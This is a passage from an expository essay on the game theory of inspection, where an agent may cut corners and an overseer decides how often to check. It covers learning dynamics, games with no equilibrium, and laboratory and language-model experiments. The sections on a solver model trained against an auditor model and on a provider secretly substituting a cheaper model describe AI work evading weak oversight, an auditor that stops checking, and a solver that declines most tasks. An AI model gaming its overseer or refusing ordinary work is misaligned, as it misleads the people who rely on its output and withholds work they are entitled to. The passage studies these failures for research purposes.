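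In 2020, Emmanouil-Vasileios Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved a related result about a family of rules called *follow the regularised leader*, which includes the replicator equations and a form of gradient play. A player who uses one of these rules favours the choices that would have done best so far, but holds back from extremes. Under these rules, no mixed equilibrium draws in play from all nearby starting points. This agrees with the closed loops derived above for the checking game. The result doesn't apply to the optimistic rule, which also uses a forecast.

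In 2023, Jason Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that players know only their own payoffs. They proved that in some games, every rule under which play evolves continuously has at least one starting point from which play never reaches a Nash equilibrium. The checking game isn't one of these games, since a rule that used both players' payoffs could move straight towards the equilibrium rates of 0.25 and 0.2. Their result matters more for attempts to justify Nash equilibrium in general as the outcome of learning.

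All of this is separate from the limits on how well rational players can forecast each other, because a player following most of these rules does not try to work out what the other player intends.

### When chance ends the cycle

With 1,000 agents, the violation rate cannot be 0.0001, because a single violator makes it 0.001. Ishikawa and Fontanari study what happens when a cycle takes a small population close to such limits. In their model, a citizen compares the payoff from one encounter with that of another randomly chosen citizen. If the other citizen did better, the first copies him with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Inspectors learn from each other in the same way.

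Players who learn by copying others can't pick up a choice that no one is making, so if the last criminal reforms, crime never returns. Chance eventually eliminates one of the two choices in each population, and the penalty affects which one. The cycles then end, with everyone in each group behaving alike.

We can see how from the conserved quantity. Take 1,000 agents and 1,000 overseers in the checking game, with half of each group making each choice at the start. With the usual penalty of 10, the number of agents who cut corners falls to about 9 at the lowest point of the loop. With a penalty of 20, it would fall to 0.04, so in practice bad work would almost certainly die out on the first loop. An agent who has just suffered a large penalty is very likely to stop cutting corners, while overseers change more slowly because they have less to gain.

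A penalty barely larger than the gain also tends to eliminate bad work, but in a different way. If the penalty is 2.1, agents have little reason to stop cutting corners even when checks are common. Bad work stays common for so long that every overseer starts checking. Once no overseer trusts, none can learn to trust again, and the agents slowly stop cutting corners because the penalty is still slightly larger than the gain.

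Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with 100,000 runs for each setting and the same values of r and k as in the checking game. They found this U-shaped pattern. Crime almost always died out when penalties were very large or barely exceeded the gain, and it was most likely to take over in between. The ratio of gain to penalty wasn't enough to predict the result. A penalty of 10 didn't suppress crime effectively when the gain was small, but a larger penalty did when the gain was larger in the same proportion.

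The penalty again stops mattering when there are very few inspectors. A small group reaches agreement much faster than a large one, so the inspectors all settle on one choice before the crime rate has moved far. If crime starts below k/r, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so they all stop and crime then spreads to everyone. If it starts above k/r, they all inspect and crime disappears. With only a handful of police, a town that starts with little crime would therefore end up with more crime than a town that starts with a lot of it.

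These results depend heavily on the assumption that once everyone has abandoned a choice, no one tries it again. A new analyst who had never met the old ones could try cutting corners, and a manager might stop checking simply because she was tired of finding nothing. Either would restart the cycle. Ishikawa and Fontanari go too far in suggesting that policy should aim for very heavy or very light penalties. Still, the simulations show that a result about infinitely many people can be misleading about a small office, where a cycle may end at its first low point.

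### Rewards that change during training

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a pair of language models that learn together. The agent, called the solver, writes a program for a given task or declines to answer. The overseer, called the auditor, sees the task and the program, then either writes a single test meant to expose a bug or lets the program pass.

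Their simplified model of this pair is the checking game in different notation. The gain g is the benefit that ordinary training is assumed to give to plausible wrong answers, and the penalty p is the difference between the solver's rewards after a good and a bad verdict. The equilibrium rate of wrong answers is

(cost of an audit + penalty for a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm),

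which is k/r again. Agarwal and colleagues note that the mixed equilibrium doesn't attract learners in general. They also don't want to end up there, since what a user wants is correct answers without audits, which isn't an equilibrium at all. Their proposal is to keep changing the rewards while the models learn, so as to hold play near that outcome.

They tested this on two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In each of 80 training rounds, first the solver and then the auditor adjusted to the current rewards. A controller then scored the pair on separate tasks, giving 1 for a correct answer that the auditor passed, 0.5 for a wrong answer that it caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong answer that it missed. The controller used past scores to choose the next round's rewards from a list of eight schemes.

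On a fixed set of 200 held-out tasks, the share of the solver's outputs that were wrong answers fell from 61.9 per cent at the start to 28.6 per cent by the end. The final share was 60.8 per cent with a fixed scheme that rewarded only correct results, 59.8 per cent with one of the eight schemes held fixed throughout, and 62.2 per cent when only the solver was trained.

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. To test whether it declined the right tasks, Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer them all. On the tasks it would have declined, 86 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 58 per cent over all tasks, so it had learned something about which answers to withhold.

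Results were mixed on LiveCodeBench, an outside set of programming problems. Wrong answers fell to 56.75 per cent, compared with 84 per cent under the simple fixed rewards. But the solver also gave fewer correct answers than under those rewards, and the pair's total score was lower than that of the original models before training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute these shortfalls to the solver refusing many unfamiliar tasks. The scoring table contributes to the low score because it gives less for a refusal than for a wrong answer that the auditor catches. If the auditor would catch more than about 73 per cent of the solver's mistakes, the pair scores higher when the solver answers a task it is sure to get wrong than when it refuses.

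The main comparison rests on a single training run for each method, so luck could account for some of the difference. Even if the improvement is real, instability may not be what limited the other methods. If it were, we might expect the fixed schemes to produce cycles, with auditing declining and then recovering as unchecked mistakes accumulated. But in the run that held one of the eight schemes fixed, auditing collapsed and did not recover. Midway through training, the auditor let programs pass without a test 99.7 per cent of the time, although the solver was still wrong more than half the time.

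One explanation is that the auditor found bugs too rarely for a test to be worth the risk of a penalty. Never auditing would then be a pure equilibrium, as in the checking game when checks miss most bad work. Another explanation is that the training method, which compares eight attempts at the same prompt and reinforces the better ones, usually had nothing to compare. At a rate of 99.7 per cent, all eight attempts would be identical about 98 per cent of the time. Auditing would then have died out much as crime does in Ishikawa and Fontanari's populations.

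The two fixed schemes also gave the solver less reason to decline. One gave no reward for declining. The other gave 0.1 for declining but the same for an unnoticed wrong answer, so once auditing had stopped, the solver could only gain by guessing. Several of the controller's other schemes made declining worthwhile even without an auditor. Under one of them, the penalty for an unnoticed wrong answer was 0.55, and the solver would do better to decline whenever its chance of being right was below about 42 per cent.

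A fall in wrong answers is weak evidence about stability, because rewards for declining can reduce wrong answers even without a game between two players. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5 per cent of tasks and gave wrong answers to only 1 per cent. A solver that declines this often is useless as a coding assistant, and the one trained with changing rewards was much better because it still attempted many tasks.

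Further tests suggest that most of the change was in the solver. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training. With the untrained auditor, the final solver scored 0.176 and the original one scored −0.053. The final solver also did well with auditors from every later stage. If the result had depended on the controller keeping the solver and auditor in balance, swapping one of them should have lowered the scores more. Changing the rewards half as often, with longer training between changes, gave better results, although this too was a single run.

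The controller did not converge on one scheme either. It used each of the eight schemes between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. The solver may have learned from the average of the eight, which on the whole rewarded declining more than the fixed schemes did. Researchers could test this by training one pair with that average held fixed and another with the schemes in random order. If both did as well as the pair trained with the controller, the controller's choices would not have improved the result.

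## Checking games with no equilibrium at all

Players who learn may circle the equilibrium of the checking game forever, but at least it has one. Some closely related games don't.

Nash's theorem assumes that each player has finitely many pure strategies, can mix them in any proportions without penalty, and gets from a mixed strategy the average of the pure strategies' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The last assumption makes a player's expected payoff linear in the probabilities that player chooses.

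Plotting the checking game on a square, with the violation rate x along the bottom and the checking rate y up the side, shows why these conditions matter. The agent's best response is x = 1 when y is below 0.2 and x = 0 when y is above it. At y = 0.2, any violation rate is a best response, which adds a horizontal segment joining the two vertical ones. His best responses therefore form an unbroken line from the bottom of the square to the top. The overseer's form an unbroken line from one side to the other, with a step at x = 0.25. Two such lines must cross, and they do so at the equilibrium. If something removes the joining segments, the lines may not cross, in which case there is no equilibrium.

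### When rolling a die costs something

Suppose the manager needs 0.01 of an hour, or 36 seconds, to roll a die. Any mixture of checking and trusting then gives her a weighted average of the two payoffs, minus 0.01. The better payoff is at least as high as that average, so she would do better to choose the option with the better payoff without rolling. This is true whatever the analyst does, as long as rolling takes any time at all, so she never randomises in equilibrium. The analyst then has a single best response to her fixed choice and doesn't randomise either. But no pair of fixed choices is stable, so the game has no equilibrium, even if the analyst can randomise instantly.

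Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, find the same problem in games where players choose computer programs and running a program lowers its player's payoff. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, the reduction is 1 for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for a program that randomises. A player who randomises would do better by switching to the best fixed move, and no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium.

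They also show that the problem can arise even when randomising isn't directly penalised. Suppose that programs can toss fair coins and are penalised only for steps beyond the first 10,000. A program that stops after at most T tosses can produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^T, which rules out 1/3. In the checking game, the analyst could produce his rate of 1/4 with two tosses, but the manager couldn't produce her rate of 1/5 with any fixed number. With ten tosses, she could check with probability 204/1024, and he would always cut corners, or with probability 205/1024, and he would always be careful.

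Halpern and Pass prove that if randomising carries no penalty, an equilibrium exists for players who choose among finitely many deterministic programs, as long as a computer can calculate the payoffs and probabilities. They add that there is no penalty if the probabilities only describe what each player believes about the other. There is also none with Harsanyi's small private differences in payoffs, because nobody rolls a die, so the rates of 0.243 and 0.205 found earlier for slightly varying payoffs remain an equilibrium however large the penalty for randomising is. Such a penalty is therefore a more serious problem for two automated systems with constant payoffs than for a manager and an analyst whose workloads vary.

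### Effort on a continuous scale

An overseer who decides how much effort to put into a check has infinitely many choices. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a mixed equilibrium still exists if each player's choices form a closed and bounded range and payoffs vary continuously with them. His result covers checks that improve gradually with effort, but an equilibrium may not exist when a tiny difference in effort decides who wins.

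Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published the classic example in 1957. It can be told as a customs story in which a smuggler and an inspector each divide a day's effort between two crossings, and the inspector has a head start worth half a day at the second. The smuggler scores 1 if he outdoes her at either crossing and −1 if she outdoes him at both. If they tie at one and she wins at the other, he scores 0. Her score is the negative of his.

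Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, set out what each side can guarantee. The smuggler can average at least 1/3 by giving the first crossing none, half or all of his effort, with equal probability. The inspector can keep his average to at most 3/7 by giving that crossing a quarter of her effort with probability 1/7, half with probability 2/7 and all with probability 4/7. Neither can guarantee anything better. The game therefore has no equilibrium, because the smuggler's average in one would have to be at least 3/7, or he could gain by changing his strategy, and also at most 1/3, or the inspector could gain by changing hers.

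Each player sometimes wants to put slightly less than half a day into the first crossing but still more than the other does. There is no largest amount of time below half a day, so a player may have no best choice.

Rounding effort to whole units makes the game finite and restores an equilibrium. Aspect and Ewerhart find that the smuggler then averages 2/5 if the day has an even number of units, but anything from 1/3 to 1/2 if the number is odd, depending on how the rounded game treats near-ties. Using smaller units doesn't remove this discrepancy. An analyst who approximates a continuous game with a finite one on a computer may therefore get an answer that depends more on the choice of grid than on the original game.

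The failure also disappears under small changes to the game. An equilibrium exists if the head start is slightly more than half a day, in which case the smuggler averages 1/3, or slightly less, in which case he averages 1/2. The rule for ties matters even more. If the inspector wins ties, there is an equilibrium in which the smuggler chooses either crossing with equal probability, the inspector puts half or all of her effort into the first crossing with equal probability, and the smuggler averages 0. If the smuggler wins ties, he can get through every time by putting everything into the first crossing. Real inspectorates have some rule for close cases, so the example is more a warning about models than a prediction about customs posts.

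Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that jumps in payoffs at ties, or at similar fixed relations between the players' choices, don't prevent an equilibrium if two main conditions hold. Roughly, the players' total payoff must not suddenly fall at a jump, and each player must be able to move slightly away from a jump without scoring less. The customs game breaks the second condition at the edge of the range. If both players put everything into the first crossing, the smuggler scores 0. He can't put in more, and if he puts in slightly less, he scores −1.

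Philip Reny gave a more general condition in 1999. *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) explains it through two simpler conditions. *Payoff security* means that each player can nearly guarantee their current payoff even if the others shift their strategies slightly. *Reciprocal upper semicontinuity* means that whenever one player's payoff jumps down, another player's jumps up. A game has a mixed equilibrium if both conditions hold when players can randomise. The second condition always holds in a zero-sum game. Carmona shows that the customs game has payoff security when players make fixed choices but not when they randomise.

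For example, suppose the inspector puts half her effort into the first crossing with probability 2/5 and all of it with probability 3/5. A smuggler who puts everything into the second crossing gets an average payoff of 3/5. If she reduces the half by a few seconds, his average falls to 1/5, and no strategy guarantees him more than 2/5 against every such reduction.

### An agent that forgets

A finite game can also lack an equilibrium if a player forgets what they have done. Wichardt (2008) gave an example in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned it into a penalty shoot-out in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot goes wide if her two choices differ, and otherwise she scores unless the goalkeeper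 jumps to the side she chose.

Suppose the goalkeeper jumps each way half the time. If the shooter tosses a coin at each decision, her choices match half the time, so she scores a quarter of the time. If she always chooses left, she scores half the time. Whatever the goalkeeper does, she does best to stick to one side. But then he will jump to that side, and she will want to switch sides.

The averaging condition fails here. "Always left" and "always right" are equally good against this goalkeeper, but choosing left or right with probability one half at each decision is worse than either. If she could toss one coin and remember the result, she would score half the time and an equilibrium would exist. Tewolde and colleagues exclude this because remembering the result is a form of memory.

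An agent made up of two programs that can't communicate faces the same difficulty. Suppose one program prepares the figures in the checking game and the other writes the notes. If one works carefully and the other carelessly, the mismatch is obvious and the agent loses 10. Programs that randomise independently will sometimes mismatch, so the agent always does best with a fixed choice for both. The usual cycle of best responses then means there is no equilibrium.

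Tewolde and colleagues argue that AI systems will often be forgetful by design, because developers delete private data, run many copies at once or test a system without letting it remember the tests. An equilibrium can still exist when a system forgets, as in the earlier example where an overseer erased a system's memory between tests. But there may be no quick way to tell whether a particular game has one. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has even a very close approximation to an equilibrium is, on standard assumptions, harder than any problem in the class NP.

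A weaker kind of equilibrium always exists. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, treat a forgetful player as several selves, none of whom can change what the others do. In the shoot-out, tossing a coin at both decisions is an equilibrium of this kind, because neither self can do better by changing only her own choice. But this equilibrium is a poor guide to what a shooter who could plan ahead would do, since she could double her chance of scoring by choosing a side beforehand.

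### Players with a limited range of strategies

Limited software, like forgetting, can prevent a player from using every mixed strategy. Suppose the manager's software offers only four checking rates: 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. If the manager chooses 0 or 0.1, the analyst always cuts corners, so she would switch to checking everything. If she chooses 0.3 or 1, he is always careful, so she would switch to 0. The game therefore has no equilibrium, but it would have one if she could choose between settings at random with suitable probabilities.

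The gaps between the settings cause the failure, not the limit on its own. If the software allowed any rate from 0 to 0.15, the game would have an equilibrium in which she checks 15 per cent of pages and he cuts corners on every page. She would lose 3.55 a page, compared with 1 in the ordinary equilibrium.

A trained neural network may have similar gaps. Averaging the internal settings of a network that always checks and one that never checks needn't produce a network that checks half the time. An overseer could instead keep both networks and choose between them at random, which brings back ordinary mixing if the random choice is free. (How well language models can randomise by themselves is a separate question.)

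An equilibrium also exists if the available strategies have no gaps and payoffs are continuous and *concave*, meaning that the average of two of a player's strategies gives that player at least the average of the two payoffs. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) covers ways to verify concavity and includes the forgetful shoot-out as an example. The shooter's payoff isn't concave, because averaging two good strategies gave her a worse one.

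### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

When the agent's penalty is a loss of reputation, Nash's theorem doesn't directly apply, because the violation rate also affects the agent's payoff through the overseer's expectations, and the combined effect isn't linear.

John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti proved in 1989 that games of this kind still have equilibria if payoffs vary continuously with beliefs. The idea is to hold the overseer's expectation fixed, which makes the agent's payoff linear in his own violation rate, as in an ordinary game. Continuity then ensures that there is an expectation that agents will fulfil.

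They assume finitely many players and actions, and beliefs that are correct in equilibrium. Their payoffs depend on what players believe at the start, whereas a reputation changes after a check. The reputation game still fits, because the new reputation follows from the starting belief and the result of the check by Bayes' rule. To fit, the game also needs the earlier assumption that an unexpected error reduces a reputation to 0. An error has that effect whenever the overseer expects any bad work, so a different value when she expects none would create a jump in the reputation.

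A reward for crossing a threshold can remove the equilibrium. In the earlier example, half of agents are conscientious and half of bad pages contain an error. Suppose a rule requires a check on every page, and the agent gets a bonus worth 10 if his reputation ends above 0.6, instead of a payoff that rises smoothly with reputation. Passing a check lifts his reputation above 0.6 only if more than a third of all pages are bad.

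If strategic agents expect more than a third of pages to be bad, then cutting corners would gain each of them 2 but lose them half of a bonus worth 10. They are therefore all careful, and no pages are bad, which contradicts the expectation. If they expect a third or fewer to be bad, then nobody could earn the bonus, so they all cut corners and half of all pages are bad, which also contradicts the expectation.

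Paying the bonus with a probability that rises steadily as reputation passes through 0.6 would give the game an equilibrium. When exactly a third of pages were bad, a 40 per cent chance of the bonus would make the agents indifferent. Promotion rules with a sharp cutoff are therefore harder to model than they look, although small differences in how managers judge a reputation could blur the cutoff enough to restore an equilibrium.

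### A contract that can always be improved

In the games so far, neither player could commit. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the power to commit removes the equilibrium. The overseer is a user who buys work from a language-model provider, which may secretly use a cheaper model. She sees a free but crude signal of quality, such as response length, and can then pay for a closer inspection. Before the work starts, she commits to what she will pay after each result and how often she will inspect. Payments can't be negative, so she can't fine the provider.

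One of their examples has three models, which we can call A, B and C:

| Model | Provider's cost | Chance that the free signal is good | Chance of passing an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The user wants the provider to use C, and an inspection costs her 1. If she inspects after every good signal, she has to pay 16.67 for work that passes. The provider then earns an average of 6 from C, 5 from A and 4 from B, and the difference between C and A just covers C's cost. On average, she pays the provider 6 and spends 0.6 on inspections, for a total of 6.6.

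Now suppose she inspects half as often and pays twice as much for work that passes. Each model earns the provider the same average as before, but she spends only half as much on inspections. She can repeat this as often as she likes:

| Chance of inspecting after a good signal | Payment if the work passes | User's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.67 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 33.33 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 166.67 | 6.06 |
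| 0.01 | 1,666.67 | 6.006 |

The total approaches 6 but never reaches it, so for every contract there is a better one. Saig and colleagues prove that the same happens in general unless some contract that would be best if inspections were free uses no costly inspections. The checking game would have the same problem if a manager who could commit could also set the penalty. She needs a checking rate of only 2/p, so raising the penalty p would always reduce her checking costs.

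An optimal contract exists again if the user commits only to the payments and decides whether to inspect after seeing the signal. She will then randomise only if she is indifferent. In the example, she owes 10.52 after a good signal if she doesn't inspect. If she does, she spends 1 and has a 60 per cent chance of owing 15.87, so her expected cost is also 10.52. She inspects with probability 0.525, and her expected total cost is 6.315.

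She can't improve on this by doubling the payment for inspected work. An inspection would then cost her more than paying the 10.52, so she would never inspect, and the provider would know it. The payment has to stay low enough that she is still willing to inspect, a limit she could ignore when she was able to commit.

Another remedy is to keep the commitment but forbid the overseer to pay more after an inspection than she would have paid without one. This suits cases where inspections mostly uncover faults. Under this rule, she inspects with probability 0.625, and her total is 6.375.

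Both remedies produce an optimum by restricting the user's options. She could do better than under either with a large payment and rare inspections, so the lack of an optimal contract doesn't harm her in the model. Saig and colleagues object on practical grounds, because the payments eventually exceed any budget and a provider who dislikes risk even slightly would refuse a contract that almost never pays.

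### Settling for almost

In an *approximate equilibrium*, neither player can gain more than a small amount, called the tolerance, by changing strategy. If rolling a die takes the manager 0.01 of an hour, the old rates of 0.25 and 0.2 are an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.01, because she could save only that much by not rolling. If coins limit her to a checking rate of 205/1024, the analyst could gain about 0.0005 of an hour, or less than two seconds, by always being careful.

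Approximate equilibria can still give definite predictions. Suppose randomising reduces each player's payoff by 0.005 of an hour, and neither switches strategy for a gain of less than 0.015 of an hour. Every approximate equilibrium then has a violation rate between about 0.237 and 0.253 and a checking rate between about 0.199 and 0.204. Halpern and Pass suggest that players might stay at such an equilibrium because switching strategies also takes effort.

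The tolerance has to be small compared with what is at stake, or nearly any habit would count as an equilibrium. At a tolerance of 1, even "always careful, always check" qualifies, because the manager could gain only 1 by trusting him instead.

Some games have no close approximate equilibrium either. In the customs game, the two players' possible gains from changing strategy always add up to at least 3/7 − 1/3, or 2/21, so no approximate equilibrium exists with a tolerance below 1/21. As Aspect and Ewerhart note, Stef Tijs proved in 1977 that the same is true of every zero-sum game where the two sides' best guarantees don't meet: none has approximate equilibria with arbitrarily small tolerances. In the forgetful shoot-out, the possible gains add up to at least a quarter, so one player can always improve their chances by at least an eighth.

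The user in the contract example has the opposite problem. She can get as close to the lowest total as she likes, but the contracts that do so share only an enormous payment that she will almost never have to make. If we know she is within 0.01 of the limit, we know roughly what she will spend, but not how often she will inspect or what she will promise to pay.

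## How people and language models play such games

The equilibrium makes two testable predictions. First, agents should cut corners at the rate k/r, and overseers should check at the rate g/p. Second, when one player's payoffs change, that player should behave as before and the opponent should adjust. The second prediction is less intuitive and fails more clearly.

### Higher penalties in the laboratory

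Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested both predictions with 196 participants. A higher penalty led to less checking, as the theory predicts, but also to less crime. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned some money by answering quiz questions. They then played 30 rounds in groups of two agents and two overseers, with new groups every round. Each agent could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each overseer could spend 5 points to check one particular agent, and got 10 points if that agent had stolen. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low penalty and others with the high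 one.

An overseer is indifferent between checking and not checking when half of the agents steal, whatever the penalty. Agents are indifferent between stealing and not stealing when the checking rate is 5/6 (83 per cent) under the low penalty and 5/25 (20 per cent) under the high one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the fifteen round averages.

| | Equilibrium | Sessions with the low penalty first | Sessions with the high penalty first |
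|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Checks, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Checks, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Theft was about 20 points lower under the high penalty in both orders. Checking was also lower, but only by 10 to 17 points, compared with the 63-point drop predicted in equilibrium.

The players responded to each other. A theft gained the agent 1.9 points on average when overseers checked about 52 per cent of the time and the penalty was 6, but lost him 4 when they checked about 36 per cent of the time and the penalty was 25. Agents stole more often in the first case. Overseers also checked more often when enough agents were stealing to make checks worthwhile. But in every case a large minority, and sometimes a majority, chose the worse option.

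Tsebelis expected a harsher penalty to work at first, and Rauhut found that people learn only slowly in this game. The experiment therefore counts against the equilibrium as a forecast of the first fifteen rounds after a change, but it is weaker evidence of how people would play after five hundred.

Rauhut and Junker go further and conclude that penalties deter only because people are not fully rational. They simulated players who respond to their past experience with some randomness. The simulated rates of stealing and checking closely resembled the observed ones when about half of each decision was random, but no setting matched when the randomness affected only players' estimates of how often others stole or checked. They judged the match by comparing ranges, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

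Private differences in payoffs are another possible explanation besides irrationality. In Harsanyi's version of the game, which includes such differences, a larger penalty lowers the violation rate even though every player chooses perfectly. Rauhut and Junker estimated that, among the Leipzig participants, an agent one standard deviation more inclined to steal than the average had about three times the odds of stealing in any given round. Some people presumably dislike stealing from a stranger, and that dislike isn't included in the points.

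Fines can also deter in equilibrium if the overseer collects them, as described earlier. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied an inspection game in which standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses for good behaviour increase them. In the checking game, a bonus has this effect if the overseer pays it, because she then has less reason to check. If she pays 1 whenever she checks and finds careful work, the violation rate rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The study found that fines did deter, but theory and common sense both predict this for fines of this kind, so the finding can't show which is right. The Leipzig experiment is a better test because its penalty didn't change the overseers' payoffs.

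### Raising a single prize

The cleanest test of the second prediction changes one payoff in a simple game. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had University of Virginia students play each version of matching pennies once, for money. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player does better at Top-Left and Bottom-Right, and the column player does better at the other two outcomes. In the basic version, each player earns 80 cents for the better result and 40 cents for the worse one.

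Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's payoff at Top-Left. The column player's payoffs stayed the same, so the row player should still choose Top half the time.

| Row player's prize at Top-Left | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

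The row players tried for the large prize and avoided the small one. The column players, whose prizes never changed, changed their play nearly as much as they would in equilibrium.

The row players were right to choose Top. Four of the 25 column players (16 per cent) chose Left, so Top earned 85 cents on average and Bottom 74. If only three had chosen Left, Bottom would have paid slightly better. When the best choice depends on one person in 25, the equilibrium gives players very little guidance, so it's not surprising that they chose the row with the largest prize.

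Goeree and Holt report that such behaviour persists with practice, citing repeated experiments by Jack Ochs on a game with a similar asymmetry.

### Equilibrium among players who make mistakes

In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed an equilibrium concept that allows for errors, called *quantal response equilibrium*. Each player chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and mistakes become rarer as they become more expensive. In the usual version, the probability of a choice is proportional to

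e^(λ × expected payoff),

where λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 every choice is equally likely. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The expected payoffs come from the opponent's actual frequencies, mistakes included, so each player has correct beliefs and only the choices are noisy.

In the checking game, this equilibrium is the resting point of smoothed fictitious play described earlier, with λ in place of 1/T. Here is what happens at λ = 1 when the agent's gain from cutting corners doubles:

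| Gain, g | Violation rate, Nash | Checking rate, Nash | Violation rate, quantal response | Checking rate, quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.134 | 0.386 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.256 | 0.506 |

The agent now responds to his own payoff. Suppose his gain from cutting corners doubled and the violation rate stayed at 0.134. The overseer's payoffs would not change, so she would still check 38.6 per cent of the time. But cutting corners would then be more attractive to the agent, so he would do it more often. In the Nash equilibrium, the overseer is indifferent and can double her checks without any change in the violation rate, whereas a noisy overseer checks more only if the violation rate rises.

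The same model explains much of the Leipzig results. With λ = 0.2 per point, it predicts theft rates of 59 per cent under the low penalty and 28 per cent under the high one, and checking rates of 54 and 39 per cent. In the sessions that began with the low penalty, the midpoints of the observed ranges were about 60 and 40 per cent for theft and 52 and 36 per cent for checks. The model overestimates the fall in theft, but its checking rates are much closer to the observed ones than the Nash rates of 83 and 20 per cent are.

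Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, fitted a version with risk-averse players to a range of two-by-two games. They report that it explained the data very well, and that the estimated risk aversion was similar across games and close to estimates from auctions and lotteries. This consistency makes it less likely that the model fits well only because its noise and risk-aversion parameters are both free.

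Quantal response equilibrium cannot fully explain play in the game with the 320-cent prize. The students chose Top 96 per cent of the time, but if both players share the same λ, the model predicts at most about 85 per cent, whatever the value of λ. With too much noise, the row player responds too weakly to the prize, and with too little, the column player stops choosing Left. Allowing for risk aversion would widen the gap, since Top is the riskier choice.

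The equilibrium prediction probably fails because it assumes that players have correct beliefs about what others will do. Someone who plays a game once has no record of others' choices. Goeree and Holt discuss models in which people reason only a few steps ahead, or less and less reliably at each step. A row player who stops after one step chooses the option that could pay 320 cents.

### Professionals, averages and sequences

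Athletes have far more practice at such games. A tennis server wants to send the ball where the receiver doesn't expect it, and a penalty taker wants to do the same against a goalkeeper. A player who mixes in equilibrium must be indifferent between the two sides, so serves to the left and to the right should win the point equally often. Researchers can compare those success rates without asking the player anything.

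Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) studied serves at Wimbledon. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied penalty kicks. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) reads this literature as showing that these professionals come closer to the equilibrium mix than laboratory subjects do.

Few overseers work under such conditions. A tennis server sees the result within seconds, plays the same game thousands of times, and faces an opponent who is paid to spot habits. The players' interests are also exactly opposed, so they can't both gain from tacit cooperation. These studies bear mainly on the first prediction, because a point is worth the same whichever side it is won on. They don't show that professionals would ignore a change in their own payoffs.

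Foster describes a common laboratory pattern in which a group's overall frequencies approach the equilibrium while individual players depart from it, citing Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment and its 1990 re-examination by James Brown and Robert Rosenthal.

In the checking game, a manager can lose much more by checking in a predictable pattern than by checking at random at the same rate. A manager who reworks every fifth page checks at exactly the equilibrium rate of 0.2. Once the analyst notices the pattern, he works carefully on those pages and cuts corners on the rest. He gains 1.6 a page, and she loses 3.4, more than three times her equilibrium loss.

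### Six language models and a raised prize

A language model produces text by sampling from a probability distribution, so it might seem well suited to playing at random. Foster tested this with three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

The game was Goeree and Holt's, with the row player's prize at Top-Left set to 2, 4 or 8 times a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000. Every other prize was one or two times the base. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time at every multiplier, while the column player chooses Left 50 per cent of the time when the multiplier is 2, 25 per cent when it is 4 and 12.5 per cent when it is 8.

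Each model played both roles, with one game per conversation, against "another participant". The instructions listed the payoffs but did not mention randomising, and no money was paid. Foster named the actions with letters and varied the letters and their order in twelve ways. Each open-weight model gave 40 replies to every version of the prompt, and each commercial model gave 10.

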